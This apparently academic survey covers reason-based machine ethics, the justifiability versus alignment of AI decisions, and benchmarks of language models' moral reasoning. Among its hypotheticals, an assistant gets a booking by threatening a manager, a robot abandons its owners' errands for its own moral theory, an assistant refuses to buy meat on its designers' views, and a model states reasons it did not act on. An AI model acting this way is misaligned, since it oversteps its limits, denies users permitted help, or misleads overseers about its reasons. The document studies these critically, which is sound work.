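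Knoks and Slavkovik think a more serious problem is that reasons come in different kinds. A promise and a harm can't always be added up like amounts, and neither can the different ways an action is good. For example, smoking is pleasant but unhealthy, while running is healthy but uncomfortable. A single reward treats all of these qualities as larger or smaller amounts of one thing.

### Three reward-based systems

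Knoks and Slavkovik use this analysis to assess three earlier systems. In the earliest, by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them. It can do either immediately, or ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If the two possibilities are equally likely, asking first earns 2 points on average, so it is the best policy.

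The system has a definite moral standard, so it makes sense to call the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. But by that standard, killing the three people is right in one of the states, and an agent that killed them there without asking would have acted just as rightly. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, because it maximizes *expected* reward. This criticism seems to assume that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts. If it depends only on what the agent could know, as some philosophers conclude from Thomson's light-switch case, then an agent in this position ought to ask before killing anyone.

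A 2019 system by Noothigattu and colleagues learned to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. During play, it switched between a policy for scoring points and another learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The rewards it inferred from the demonstrations included about −0.97 for eating a ghost, but also +0.55 for clearing the board. Knoks and Slavkovik object that these rewards mix morality with the game, which leaves no moral standard for calling an action right or wrong. An observer could still judge the agent by a rule against eating ghosts, but nothing inside the agent represents that rule separately.

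Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2026) use a separate reward for each value and rank the values. The agent first maximizes the reward for the highest-ranked value, then the reward for the next, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik find this system the closest to their own account, since separate rewards can represent different reasons. They mainly object that the ranking never changes, although which of two considerations matters more can depend on the situation. They also object that one of the "ethical" values is the agent's success at its own task. If this value ranks above another, the agent will sometimes learn to put its task before morality.

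### Restricting a learning agent by reasons

Baum and colleagues keep reinforcement learning but take the moral decision out of the reward. Their example is a small grid world in which a robot must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. People walk around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Knoks and Slavkovik also list Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) among the few approaches in machine ethics that appeal to reasons.

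At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that a person is on the bridge or in the water.
2. It finds the default rules that these facts trigger. A person on the bridge is a reason to wait, and a person in the water is a reason to rescue them.
3. It checks whether any single move would comply with all of the resulting obligations. If someone on the bridge is blocking its way to a drowning person, no move does, and the obligations conflict.
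4. It works out the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random, because otherwise it might never act at all.
5. It rules out every move that violates an obligation in that scenario, and takes whichever remaining move is best for delivering the parcel.

Dargasz, who built the first version of this agent, treats prohibitions and tasks differently. If the robot must not push anybody, it can still continue its delivery with other moves. If it has to rescue somebody, a separate neural network takes control until the person is out of the water. This network also learned from rewards how to carry out a rescue, but the rules determine whether the robot should attempt one.

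### Feedback that gives a reason

The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, who may be a person or a program. When the robot does something wrong, the judge tells it what it should have done and why. Baum and colleagues think people would find this easy, since they criticise one another in much the same way. If the feedback is "this was wrong for reason P; do F", the robot adds the rule "if P, then F" unless it already has that rule. It then ranks this rule above every rule it was following in that scenario.

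For example, the robot ignores a drowning person, and the judge says that it should have rescued her because she was in the water. The robot adds a rule about rescues. Later, somebody on the bridge blocks the way to another drowning person. The robot has not ranked the rule about rescues against its rule about waiting, so it picks a scenario at random and waits. The judge repeats the criticism, and the robot ranks the rule about rescues above the rule about waiting.

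The procedure seems to learn too much from some criticisms. Suppose the robot correctly waits for a woman on the bridge but fails to return her greeting, and the judge says that it should have greeted her because she said hello. The robot adds a rule about greetings and ranks it above the only rule it was following, the one against pushing people into the water. The two rules did not conflict, but if they ever do, the robot will follow the greeting rule. Canavotto's precedents avoid this mistake because they rank only reasons that favoured opposite outcomes.

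A judge who changes her mind causes a worse problem, because the published procedure adds rankings and never removes any. If she now says that the robot should have waited instead of attempting the rescue, each rule will outrank the other. Under Horty's definitions, the rules then defeat each other, and the only proper scenario is empty. The robot has no obligations in such a conflict and delivers its parcel, even if that means pushing someone off the bridge. Repeating either criticism would not help, because an empty scenario contains no rules for the right one to outrank. Baum and colleagues recognise that people's feedback may be inconsistent but leave the problem to future work.

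### Results from the bridge

Dargasz tested the robot on a grid of seven squares by seven, with a program as the judge. The program contained both rules and ranked rescues first, and the robot learned both the rules and the ranking from its feedback. For comparison, Dargasz used an earlier method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to train an agent on a single reward, with a weight large enough to guarantee that moral behaviour earns the most. These are the results of 1,000 test runs for each agent:

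| | Reason-based agent | Reward-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which somebody was in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent pushed people only in the 44 runs where its obligations conflicted, as its ranking of them required. The reward-based agent had learned that a drowning person stays afloat long enough for it to wait until the bridge is clear. It had also learned where people fall in and went there in advance instead of finishing its delivery, so it carried out more rescues.

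The reward-based agent produced better outcomes for the people. Dargasz replies that this agent relied on peculiarities of one simulated world, and that an agent that behaved this way would be unsafe in the real world. The judge was assumed not to know how long people can stay afloat, so it was reasonable to teach the robot to hurry.

The reply has some force, but the reason-based agent relied on such peculiarities too. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the reward-based agent made 61 rescues in the 791 runs that needed one, and the reason-based agent made 99 in 396. The reason-based agent still had the right reasons, but its rescue network kept steering it to the old spot. Its practical advantage was that only this network needed retraining. For the reward-based agent, Dargasz had to retrain everything and recalculate the moral weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2. Since that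 weight changes with the place where people fall in, it can hardly measure how much saving them matters.

Dargasz then made drowning a matter of chance and started each run from a conflict. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed somebody in 456 of 1,000 runs and completed 761 rescues. With a 30% chance, the results were 450 pushes and only 413 rescues. The robot behaved the same way in both settings because its rules don't include probabilities. This keeps its priorities stable when a risk rises from 10% to 11%, but it also meant the robot kept hurrying when its pushes outnumbered its rescues. Dargasz could not compare it with the reward-based agent in this test because the method for calculating the moral weight works only in a predictable world.

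The robot and its judge could also agree about the reasons but disagree about what to do. Under the judge's program, the robot should stay off an occupied bridge altogether. The robot had learned only to avoid bumping into people, because its training penalized nothing else.

### A therapy assistant

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend this design to almost any kind of AI agent, including language models. They object to agents in which a single policy handles both goals and moral requirements, because nobody can then inspect or correct the moral part separately. In GRACE, a *moral module* applies default rules and lists the permitted types of action, such as protecting a piece of information. A *decision-making module*, which contains the original agent, then chooses a specific action that belongs to a permitted type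 and serves the agent's goals. A guard checks the action before the system carries it out. A *moral adviser*, who might be a user or a committee of experts, gives feedback with reasons, as the judge did.

The two modules can't be entirely independent. In one of Dargasz's tests, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. A robot that had learned its delivery route without the moral restriction kept trying to cross the blocked bridge and delivered none of 1,000 parcels. After training with the restriction in place, it used the other bridge and delivered them all.

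Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant, though they don't recommend rushing AI into therapy. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second ranks higher. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant cannot send help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing.

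The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger, because it could foresee the harm. The moral module adds a rule about reporting foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. The new rule is sensible, but even under the old rules the assistant could have kept the patient talking or given him the number of a crisis line without telling anyone where he was. The decision-making module was therefore partly at fault, and the new rule doesn't correct that.

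In the next case, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules now apply:

| Rule | Triggered by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Protect private information | his location | Defeated by the rule about reporting |
| Follow explicit wishes | his request | Conflicts with reporting, with no ranking |
| Report foreseeable harm | his plan | Conflicts with his wish, with no ranking |

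The moral module permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish, but neither option includes protecting his privacy. If the assistant leaves the patient alone, as he asked, and reports nothing, it has no obligation to keep his location from an advertiser. This seems wrong, and it results from Horty's definition of defeat, which doesn't require the agent to follow the higher-ranked rule.

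### Leaving the conflict to the goal-pursuing module

GRACE lets the decision-making module choose between the two options. Jahn and colleagues suggest that this module could estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would succeed, which the moral module cannot do. Choosing based on these estimates is better than choosing at random, as the robot on the bridge does. In their example, the assistant decides to call for help because this best fits its goal of providing good therapy.

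We can test the arrangement by changing only that goal and keeping the facts, the moral rules and the list of permitted actions the same. Suppose the company that runs the assistant designed it to keep patients using the service. A patient whose assistant reports him against his wishes may well cancel his subscription, so the module could choose to respect his wish and call nobody. Whether anyone tries to save the patient now depends on a commercial goal, which the separation between the modules was supposed to keep out of moral decisions.

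The moral module can show why both options were permitted, but the reason for choosing one of them lies in the decision-making module, which may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. A relative who wanted to challenge the choice would have no rule to object to.

Part of the trouble is that a ranking can be missing for two different reasons. With the twins' dinners, we have compared the promises and found neither stronger, so convenience can decide. In the therapy case, nobody has compared the patient's wish with the danger to his life. GRACE permits either action in both cases. A designer could mark the conflicts an adviser has considered and have the system refer all other serious ones to a person, while the assistant keeps the patient talking. Jahn and colleagues mention that in a more advanced version, the adviser might settle disputes between modules.

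The adviser could also settle this conflict afterwards by ranking the report above the patient's wish. But the reporting rule covers any foreseeable harm, so the assistant would then also have to report a patient who plans to go on smoking and asks it to tell nobody. Knoks and Slavkovik made the same complaint about Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' fixed ranking of values, and it applies equally to a fixed ranking of rules. To avoid this, the adviser would have to give a narrower reason, such as an immediate danger to life. Horty's rules about rankings could also help, but neither GRACE nor the robot uses them yet.

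### Finding the facts and choosing the adviser

This reasoning starts from facts that something else has to supply. In the bridge world, the simulation labels each state, so the robot always knows whether somebody is in the water. The therapy assistant has to work out from a message that a location is private, that a request expresses a wish, and that harm is foreseeable. Patients exaggerate, joke and hint, so the assistant may mistake a real threat for a figure of speech. The rule about reporting is then never triggered, and no ranking of reasons can correct the mistake. Jahn and colleagues describe which facts the moral module needs to extract from the patient's message but not how it would do so reliably.

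They cite two proof-of-concept implementations that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They give no measurements for either, and the therapy cases are worked examples on paper. A full implementation is in development. They plan to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down, how reliably it follows the rules in new situations, and whether real people can give useful advice and get good justifications in return.

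The last of these may be the hardest. In the bridge experiments, the judge was a program that never contradicted itself and had to teach only two rules and one ranking. Dargasz accepts that the quality of the robot's reasoning depends on the judge, and suggests involving ethicists or starting the robot with a few widely accepted reasons. The learning procedure can't detect a bad judge. If the program had taught the robot that the parcel matters more than a drowning person, the robot would have learned this in the same way and let people drown.

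## Judging whether a decision is justifiable and whether it is aligned

If a robot trained by such a judge let someone drown, it would be doing exactly what it had been taught. The robot would have *normative alignment*, meaning that its behaviour would agree with a specified normative standard. But its decision would not be *justifiable*, because nobody could defend it with sufficient reasons.

### Alignment with a named standard

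Calling a system "aligned" is not very informative unless the standard is specified. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers often leave the standard unspecified or confuse it with the behaviour they want from the system. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, includes the standard in the definition. We first choose an aim, such as safety, legality, ethicality or following the user's intent, and then a standard $X$ for that aim. For ethicality, $X$ might be utilitarianism or T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A system is more $X$-aligned when a larger proportion of its behaviour in contexts where $X$ is relevant is consistent with $X$.

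Baum illustrates the need to specify the aim of alignment with a story in which philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into every robot. The Jones family sends its robot shopping, but it never returns. It has left to build wells because the theory requires machines to help those in greatest need rather than run errands for comfortable people. The robot is perfectly aligned with morality, but it doesn't do what the Joneses want.

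We also need to know whose standard we are using, and whether it covers only the outcome or also how the system achieves it. Suppose Peter asks his assistant program, Adam, to book a table for his wedding anniversary, and Adam gets one by threatening the shift manager. Peter has the outcome he wanted, but Adam has violated standards that most people hold, even if Peter approves of the threat.

The proportion of decisions that are consistent with a standard counts all violations equally. A robot that lets one child drown in a thousand decisions gets the same score as a robot that is rude once in a thousand. Baum says that how high the proportion must be depends on the context and the standard. For a single decision, we only have to ask whether it is consistent with the standard.

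### No agreed test of justifiability

The literature has no single test for whether a decision is justifiable. Baum and colleagues distinguish justifiable actions from justified ones, setting aside the question of what is morally right. An action is *justifiable* if the reasons that really exist favour it overall, and *justified* if the reasons the agent has favour it overall. If a robot dives in to save what seems to be a drowning child but is actually a training dummy, its action is justified but not justifiable.

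Knoks and Slavkovik classify "justified" as a fittingness term, so the agent's own reason for acting matters. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes does the right thing but is not justified in this sense.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose that a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another.

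### Four combinations

Suppose the hospital's rule is that its assistant program must send a patient's record to her brother if she has signed a consent form, and must not send it otherwise. The assistant sends the record in all four of these cases:

| | Justifiable | Not justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | She is alert and signs the form. The assistant sends the record because she consented. | She is alert and signs the form. The assistant sends the record because it is Tuesday. |
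| Breaks the rule | Both her hands are in plaster, so she can't sign. In front of two nurses, she asks for her brother to have the record tonight. The assistant sends it because she asked. | She refuses to sign. The assistant sends the record because her brother has asked three times. |

In the Tuesday case, the assistant reaches the right verdict for an irrelevant reason. Not everyone would put this case in the right-hand column. Her consent is a good reason to send the record whether or not the assistant considered it, so Babic and colleagues could call the decision justifiable. Some would also deny that the assistant is aligned. Baum's full definition of ethical alignment covers how and why a system acts, and requires the standard to be morally justifiable. It is clearest that a decision can have one property without the other if alignment means only that the behaviour matches the standard.

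A different example may convince readers who think the Tuesday case is justifiable. Suppose the patient signs under heavy sedation, and the assistant sends her record because the form has a signature. The assistant has followed the rule, but she has not really agreed to anything. The hospital could reply that an assistant that decided which signatures count would make worse mistakes. That supports having a strict rule, but it doesn't give the patient a reason to accept this disclosure, especially if the assistant could have asked a nurse.

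The patient in plaster shows the opposite problem. The hospital wrote its rule to make sure that patients agree, and she clearly does, but the hospital didn't anticipate a patient who can't hold a pen. It might still object that signatures protect it in disputes. The assistant's decision is aligned with another standard, the patient's own wishes, so calling it misaligned without mentioning the rule would be misleading.

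### Whether the reasons exist, whether the system used them and whether it can state them

The Tuesday case is hard to classify because "it had good reasons" can mean that good reasons for the act exist, that the system acted on them, or that it can state them. These are independent. A guide dog that stops its owner at a busy road acts on a good reason but can't state it. The assistant in the Tuesday case didn't act on the patient's consent, but if it contains a language model, it could easily write afterwards that it sent the record because she consented.

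Each claim needs different evidence. Judging whether good reasons exist requires facts about the patient and a moral argument, but no knowledge of the machine. Finding out whether the assistant acted on those reasons requires inspecting it or experimenting on it, for instance by repeating the request without the consent form. If the assistant still sends the record, its decision didn't depend on the patient's consent. Finding out whether it can state its reasons only requires asking it, but its answer doesn't prove that it acted on them, as measurements on language models confirm.

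### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model if it is justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works. Their argument has four steps:

1. Trust doesn't require understanding. People trust paracetamol because of trials and regulators, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. If a simple, fair algorithm for allocating organs also reduced the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.
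2. The usual tools for explaining opaque models don't reveal why they made a decision. One of these tools, LIME, approximates the model near a single case with a simple linear formula. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME might report that a higher income would have changed the result. But the formula for Steve may not work for Stacey, because a straight line can match a curve at one point but not everywhere.
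3. Such tools promise motivating reasons, but a justification needs only normative ones. An appeals judge, for example, assesses the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what really moved her.
4. A model that is reliable and justifiable therefore deserves trust, even without an explanation.

The distinction in the third step is sound. In another example, John suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. Wanting the test explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk.

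However, if we know John's motive, we also know that he is likely to donate when he thinks he is infected, which is exactly when he shouldn't. We want to know whether to trust someone's future decisions, and motives help us predict them. Babic and colleagues accept this about people but reply that machines don't generally have discernible motives and are only useful or not.

The reply seems inadequate, because a machine without motives still responds to some facts and not to others. Suppose the penalty for red sports cars is hidden inside an opaque model. A patient who loses a few places because of his car might still have a place in the queue that his age and health could justify, so asking whether his place was justifiable would not uncover the penalty. Comparing the results of patients with different cars could uncover it, but only if someone thought to look at cars.

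The comparison with the appeals court also has limits. Babic and colleagues recognise that a bribe would be relevant to the appeal, so what influenced the judge matters at least sometimes. A trial judge also writes her own opinion, whereas Babic and colleagues think that people rather than machines should generally write the justification for a model's decision. Reviewing that justification is more like reviewing an opinion written by someone other than the judge.

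Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The first 50 places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the last 50 go to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. This order seems hard to justify, but they say someone could try if coin tosses had produced it. Whether Tom's place is justifiable would then depend partly on how the queue was made, so judging it would require knowing that. A fair lottery would put all the white patients first about once in $10^{29}$ attempts, so anyone who claimed this had happened would need excellent evidence. Babic and colleagues leave open whether the process or the outcome matters more.

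The argument shows that a description of a model's workings can't replace moral reasons, and that Tom can reasonably demand them. Its conclusion about trust depends heavily on what "reliable" means. Trials can show that a drug is reliable without explaining how it works, but they are weaker evidence about patients unlike those tested. Knowing which facts a model relies on helps us judge whether it will be reliable in new kinds of cases.

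### When the agent's own reasoning has to be sound

For Dargasz, an agent's actions are morally justifiable if its actual reasoning is sound and always guides its behaviour. Sound reasoning, in her sense, includes a comprehensive set of reasons and ranks them plausibly. An assistant that sends a patient's records because it is Tuesday fails this test, even when the patient has consented.

Dargasz presents these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so an opaque model might still be justifiable on other grounds. Her view therefore doesn't strictly contradict that of Babic and colleagues, but applying the two views can lead to different choices of agent. The effects of the reward-based agent in the first bridge experiment are easy to defend, but it had no explicit reasons to assess. The reason-based agent acted on a ranking that many people would accept, but when Dargasz made drowning more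 likely, it pushed people more often than it rescued them, which is hard to defend even if the ranking seems good.

Dargasz accepts that such a change in probabilities should arguably affect the ranking. If so, the robot's reasoning was not fully sound, and her test would also count against it. But we would have learned this from the effects rather than from reading the robot's two rules.

She also concedes that nobody can conclusively determine what sound moral reasoning is without access to the moral truth. If the moral judge follows public opinion, the only argument for the agent's reasons may be that they are popular.

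### Several justified decisions in one case

A test of justifiability can approve more than one decision in a case. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that conflicting moral positions can all be acceptable in the same case. This view, *normative moral pluralism*, has two parts. *Pluralism of considerations* means that a system weighs reasons from several moral theories and traditions, none of which automatically settles the matter. *Pluralism of decisions* means that more than one decision may be justified, if each passes a *moral threshold*.

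For example, an elder-care robot is looking after Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off essential treatment. Sedating him immediately would prevent injuries but could harm him psychologically and violate his dignity. Yaacov's robot takes account of these concerns together by using minimal sedation, guiding him without force and reassuring him. When no such compromise is available, people may reasonably choose differently. Yaacov does not attribute this to ignorance, because he thinks the rejected options can keep real moral force even for someone who has weighed everything properly.

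The threshold distinguishes this view from relativism. The system would first learn from works of moral philosophy that reject relativism, then from cases where a respectable principle leads to an indefensible result. For example, act utilitarianism might support killing one person to give his organs to five others. Within the threshold, communities can set their own priorities. People in a country with little crime may value privacy more than security, while people in a dangerous one may accept more surveillance. But no community may decide to discriminate against a religious minority.

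Two systems can therefore both make justified decisions even though each is misaligned with the other's local standard. The threshold can also reject a decision that agrees with an acceptable standard. Baum's working criterion is that a moral standard is acceptable if someone can defend it within a seriously discussed moral theory. Act utilitarianism meets this criterion, so a surgical robot that killed one patient to save five could be perfectly aligned with an acceptable standard, but Yaacov would call its decision indefensible.

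Setting the threshold means taking a position on some disputed questions. Yaacov thinks it must rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, although a strict deontologist would defend this refusal. His system, which would be based on language models, exists only as a blueprint, and he leaves open whether experts, ordinary people or both should teach it how to weigh considerations.

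### Whether democracy can justify a machine's norms

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that designers can't rely on showing that a machine's norms are correct to justify them to people who object. Reasonable people disagree about which reasons matter, how strong they are and whether there is any objective answer. Supporters of democratic approaches hope to justify the norms politically instead, on the grounds that the people affected had a say. The alternative, which Steingrüber and Baum call *epistocratic*, is to let moral experts or their theories determine the norms.

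Steingrüber and Baum point out that training a model on people's ratings is a technique for putting norms into a machine, and that either experts or the public could decide what the ratings should be. Using this technique therefore doesn't make the model's norms democratic.

One argument for democratic approaches is that large groups make better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters are independent, although real voters influence one another, and that there is a right answer, which is itself in doubt. Experts can vote too, so the theorem alone doesn't favor the public over a group of experts.

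Another argument is that democracy prevents illegitimate coercion. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think that eating meat is wrong. Supporters of democratic approaches have to establish four claims:

1. The designers can coerce users through the norms they give a machine.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. An approach based on experts could not prevent it.

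Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with every claim in this argument. If you can easily buy meat yourself or use another assistant, the designers are not coercing you, any more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food is. The second claim relies on the norm that coercion is wrong, although the argument started from uncertainty about norms. The designers might also have another justification, such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty.

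The third claim faces a bootstrapping problem, because a democratic procedure relies on norms, such as giving everyone an equal vote, that also need justification. The norms that everyone affected can agree on may also be too minimal to regulate the machine. As for the fourth claim, experts can avoid coercion by making sure that people can choose between differently aligned systems. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be sufficient alone. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable.

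A vote by patients might justify the hospital's rule to someone who would have preferred a different one. But it wouldn't address the complaint of the woman who signed under sedation, which is that she didn't consent. People can be justified in imposing a standard but not in making a particular decision that follows it.

### Whether justifiability is just another kind of alignment

Nobody can judge whether a reason is good without some moral view, but Jahn and colleagues would deny that this makes a "justifiable" decision just one that agrees with the assessor's own standard. They would argue that reasoning about what to do doesn't require a single ethical truth, since people with different theories often recognise the same reasons, as with the drowning child. But those people may still rank the reasons differently.

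A stronger reply accepts that justifiability depends on moral standards but denies that it depends on only one. Let $S$ be the set of moral positions that people can defend against the objections raised so far. We could then say that

$$d \text{ is justifiable if and only if some position in } S \text{ permits } d \text{ for reasons that apply in this case.}$$

A decision can be justifiable under this definition even if it violates many of the positions in $S$. Agreement with a standard outside $S$ doesn't make it justifiable.

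Someone could still treat "do only what is justifiable" as a standard and call compliance with it alignment. Baum's definition seems to allow this, and he considers whether public justifiability might be an aim of its own, so the objection is correct in that sense. But this standard differs in practice from the hospital's rule. A clerk can check a form for a signature without considering anybody's objections, whereas a new objection can remove a position from $S$. Deciding which positions survive also takes moral judgement, and two groups of assessors may disagree.

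### Whether someone can justify anything

A clever advocate may be able to justify any decision, just as any set of verdicts has a reasons structure if every property can count as a reason. The definition above also lets a machine appeal to a different moral position for each decision, depending on what its owner wants.

Babic and colleagues concede that people can produce false justifications, but reply that having to justify a decision forces decision-makers to make a claim that others can check. Suppose a clinic says that it treats the sickest flu patients first, but it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. We can ask whether the white patients were sicker or whether the clinic's tests missed illness in Black patients. If the clinic switches to treating the poorest patients first, the overall numbers may look more balanced, but it will have to justify the switch.

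This reply works better for a series of decisions than for a single one. If the assistant says it accepted a spoken request because the patient was alert and two nurses heard her, we can check whether it does the same for other patients. An advocate can explain away inconsistencies by inventing exceptions, and a language model can do this very easily. It is harder to explain away an experiment in which the assistant sends the record even when the patient hasn't asked. This is a good reason to keep investigating what a system acts on, even if a justification doesn't have to mention it.

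### A procedure for assessing a decision

The following procedure combines these ideas. None of the works proposes it as a whole, and nobody has tested it. The last column applies it to the patient with both hands in plaster.

| Step | Questions | The patient in plaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the standard | What is its aim, and whose is it? Does it cover the outcome, the execution or both? Did the decision comply? | The decision broke the hospital's rule but followed the patient's wishes. |
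| 2. List the reasons | What counted for and against each option, given what the system could know? What came to light later? | She asked, and her brother could help. Against this, there was no signature. The assistant could also have asked a manager. |
| 3. Raise objections | Are the facts right? Does anything disable or outweigh a reason? Which defensible positions permit the decision? | Two nurses confirm that she was alert. Positions based on welfare or autonomy permit it, but strict confidentiality does not. |
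| 4. Test the system | Does the decision change when the supposed reason is absent? | Repeat the case without her request. The assistant should now withhold the record. |
| 5. Compare its explanation | Does the reason it states match the results of the test? | It should mention her request. |
| 6. Try other cases | Does it treat the same reason the same way elsewhere? | Check its response to spoken requests from other patients. |
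| 7. Examine the standard | Who set it, and can the people it affects challenge it? | Ask whether the hospital should accept witnessed requests. |

Recording the answers separately is better than combining them into a score, because different failures need different remedies. If the decision fails only at step 1, the hospital should probably change its rule. If it fails at step 4, the hospital should change the assistant, even though sending this record was defensible. If nobody can run the test, the answer to step 4 is "unknown", and a good explanation at step 5 doesn't change that.

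The hardest question in this case is at step 2. If a manager could have approved the request within minutes, the assistant should probably have asked. If the brother needed the record before anyone with authority was available, the assistant's decision is much easier to defend.

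## Testing the reasons that language models give

Language models can easily explain their decisions, but most tests of their moral abilities have ignored the explanations. In a typical test, a researcher collects moral questions, people label the answers, and the model gets a point each time its verdict matches the label.

A high score shows that the model can predict what the labellers think. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with predicting people's answers to arithmetic questions. A system that predicted them perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so its score wouldn't show that it could divide. Matching the labellers' verdicts also doesn't show which considerations a model relied on. If every patient in a test is alert, a model that looks for consent and one that looks for a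 signature will get the same score. To distinguish them, the test needs a case such as a patient who signs while too sedated to consent.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) directly compared the reasons people and models give for moral judgments in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They chose 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions, with 100 each on commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models from the Gemma and GaMS families. For the first three topics, people and models also picked their reasons from fixed lists, one of which has ten duties adapted from Ross.

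The three largest models matched the majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of the items, but their reasons often differed from people's. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the deontology items, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the models most often chose "morally wrong" (56% to 57%).

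An excuse works if it disables a duty or outweighs it. Stealing the car does neither, so "irrelevant" is the classification that fits. "Morally wrong" is true of the theft but doesn't explain why the driver still has to pay. However, the form allowed only one answer, and someone who accepted both descriptions could have picked either, so this item alone is weak evidence. A more informative item has a dog owner say he needn't walk his dog soon because he walked him yesterday. Several models called this excuse morally wrong, although it is only a poor excuse and there was nothing wrong with walking the dog.

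The annotators also disagreed with one another about grounds:

| Grounds | Two annotators | An annotator and a model | Two of the three largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties, commonsense items | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties, deontology items | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Grounds in justice items | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The first two rows give the number of duties that both chose divided by the number that either chose. The last two give the proportion of identical choices. Machidon and colleagues see the strongest divergence in the second row, where people and models overlap least. But annotators also overlap least with one another in that row, and the two figures differ by only 0.03. The gap is larger for the status of the excuse, where the models also lean in the same direction. That shared tendency is better evidence than the low overlap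 that people and models judge on different grounds.

The results on justice are harder to interpret. The three largest models chose "not deserved" 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. "Not deserved" nearly restates the verdict that an expectation is unreasonable, and these models disagreed with the majority's verdict on 12% to 18% of the justice items. The gap may therefore come from different verdicts. The study also used only one set of instructions, and its five annotators share a broadly Central European background.

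### Scoring an analysis against experts' criteria

Instead of a fixed list of grounds, researchers can ask experts what a good analysis of each case should contain. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI agent has to act on its own. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something seriously harmful, to +3, for something essential. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether a response fulfils each criterion. The score is meant to be

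$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, m_j}{\sum_j |p_j|},$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the response fulfils a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. (The formula as printed seems to reward responses for fulfilling negative criteria, but the accompanying text rules this out.)

Suppose the case of the patient's record has three criteria: discussing her consent (+3), discussing confidentiality (+2) and recommending that the assistant post the record online (−3). An analysis that discusses only consent scores 6 out of 8, or 75. A blank page scores 3 out of 8, or 37.5, because it doesn't recommend posting the record. In the actual benchmark, negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank page would score roughly 10.

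Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen3 models, on 500 of the dilemmas. They mainly scored *thinking traces*, the text that a model produces before its final answer. Averaged across the models, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those about logical process, such as explaining how conflicting considerations bear on one another. The paper's discussion gives somewhat lower averages. Larger models were not consistently better, and scores on tests of mathematics and programming didn't predict the results.

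In another 150 examples, models had to reason within a specified moral theory. They did best with Kant's ethics (66%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (65%), and worst with David Gauthier's contractarianism (57%), the theory that morality consists of rules that self-interested people would agree to.

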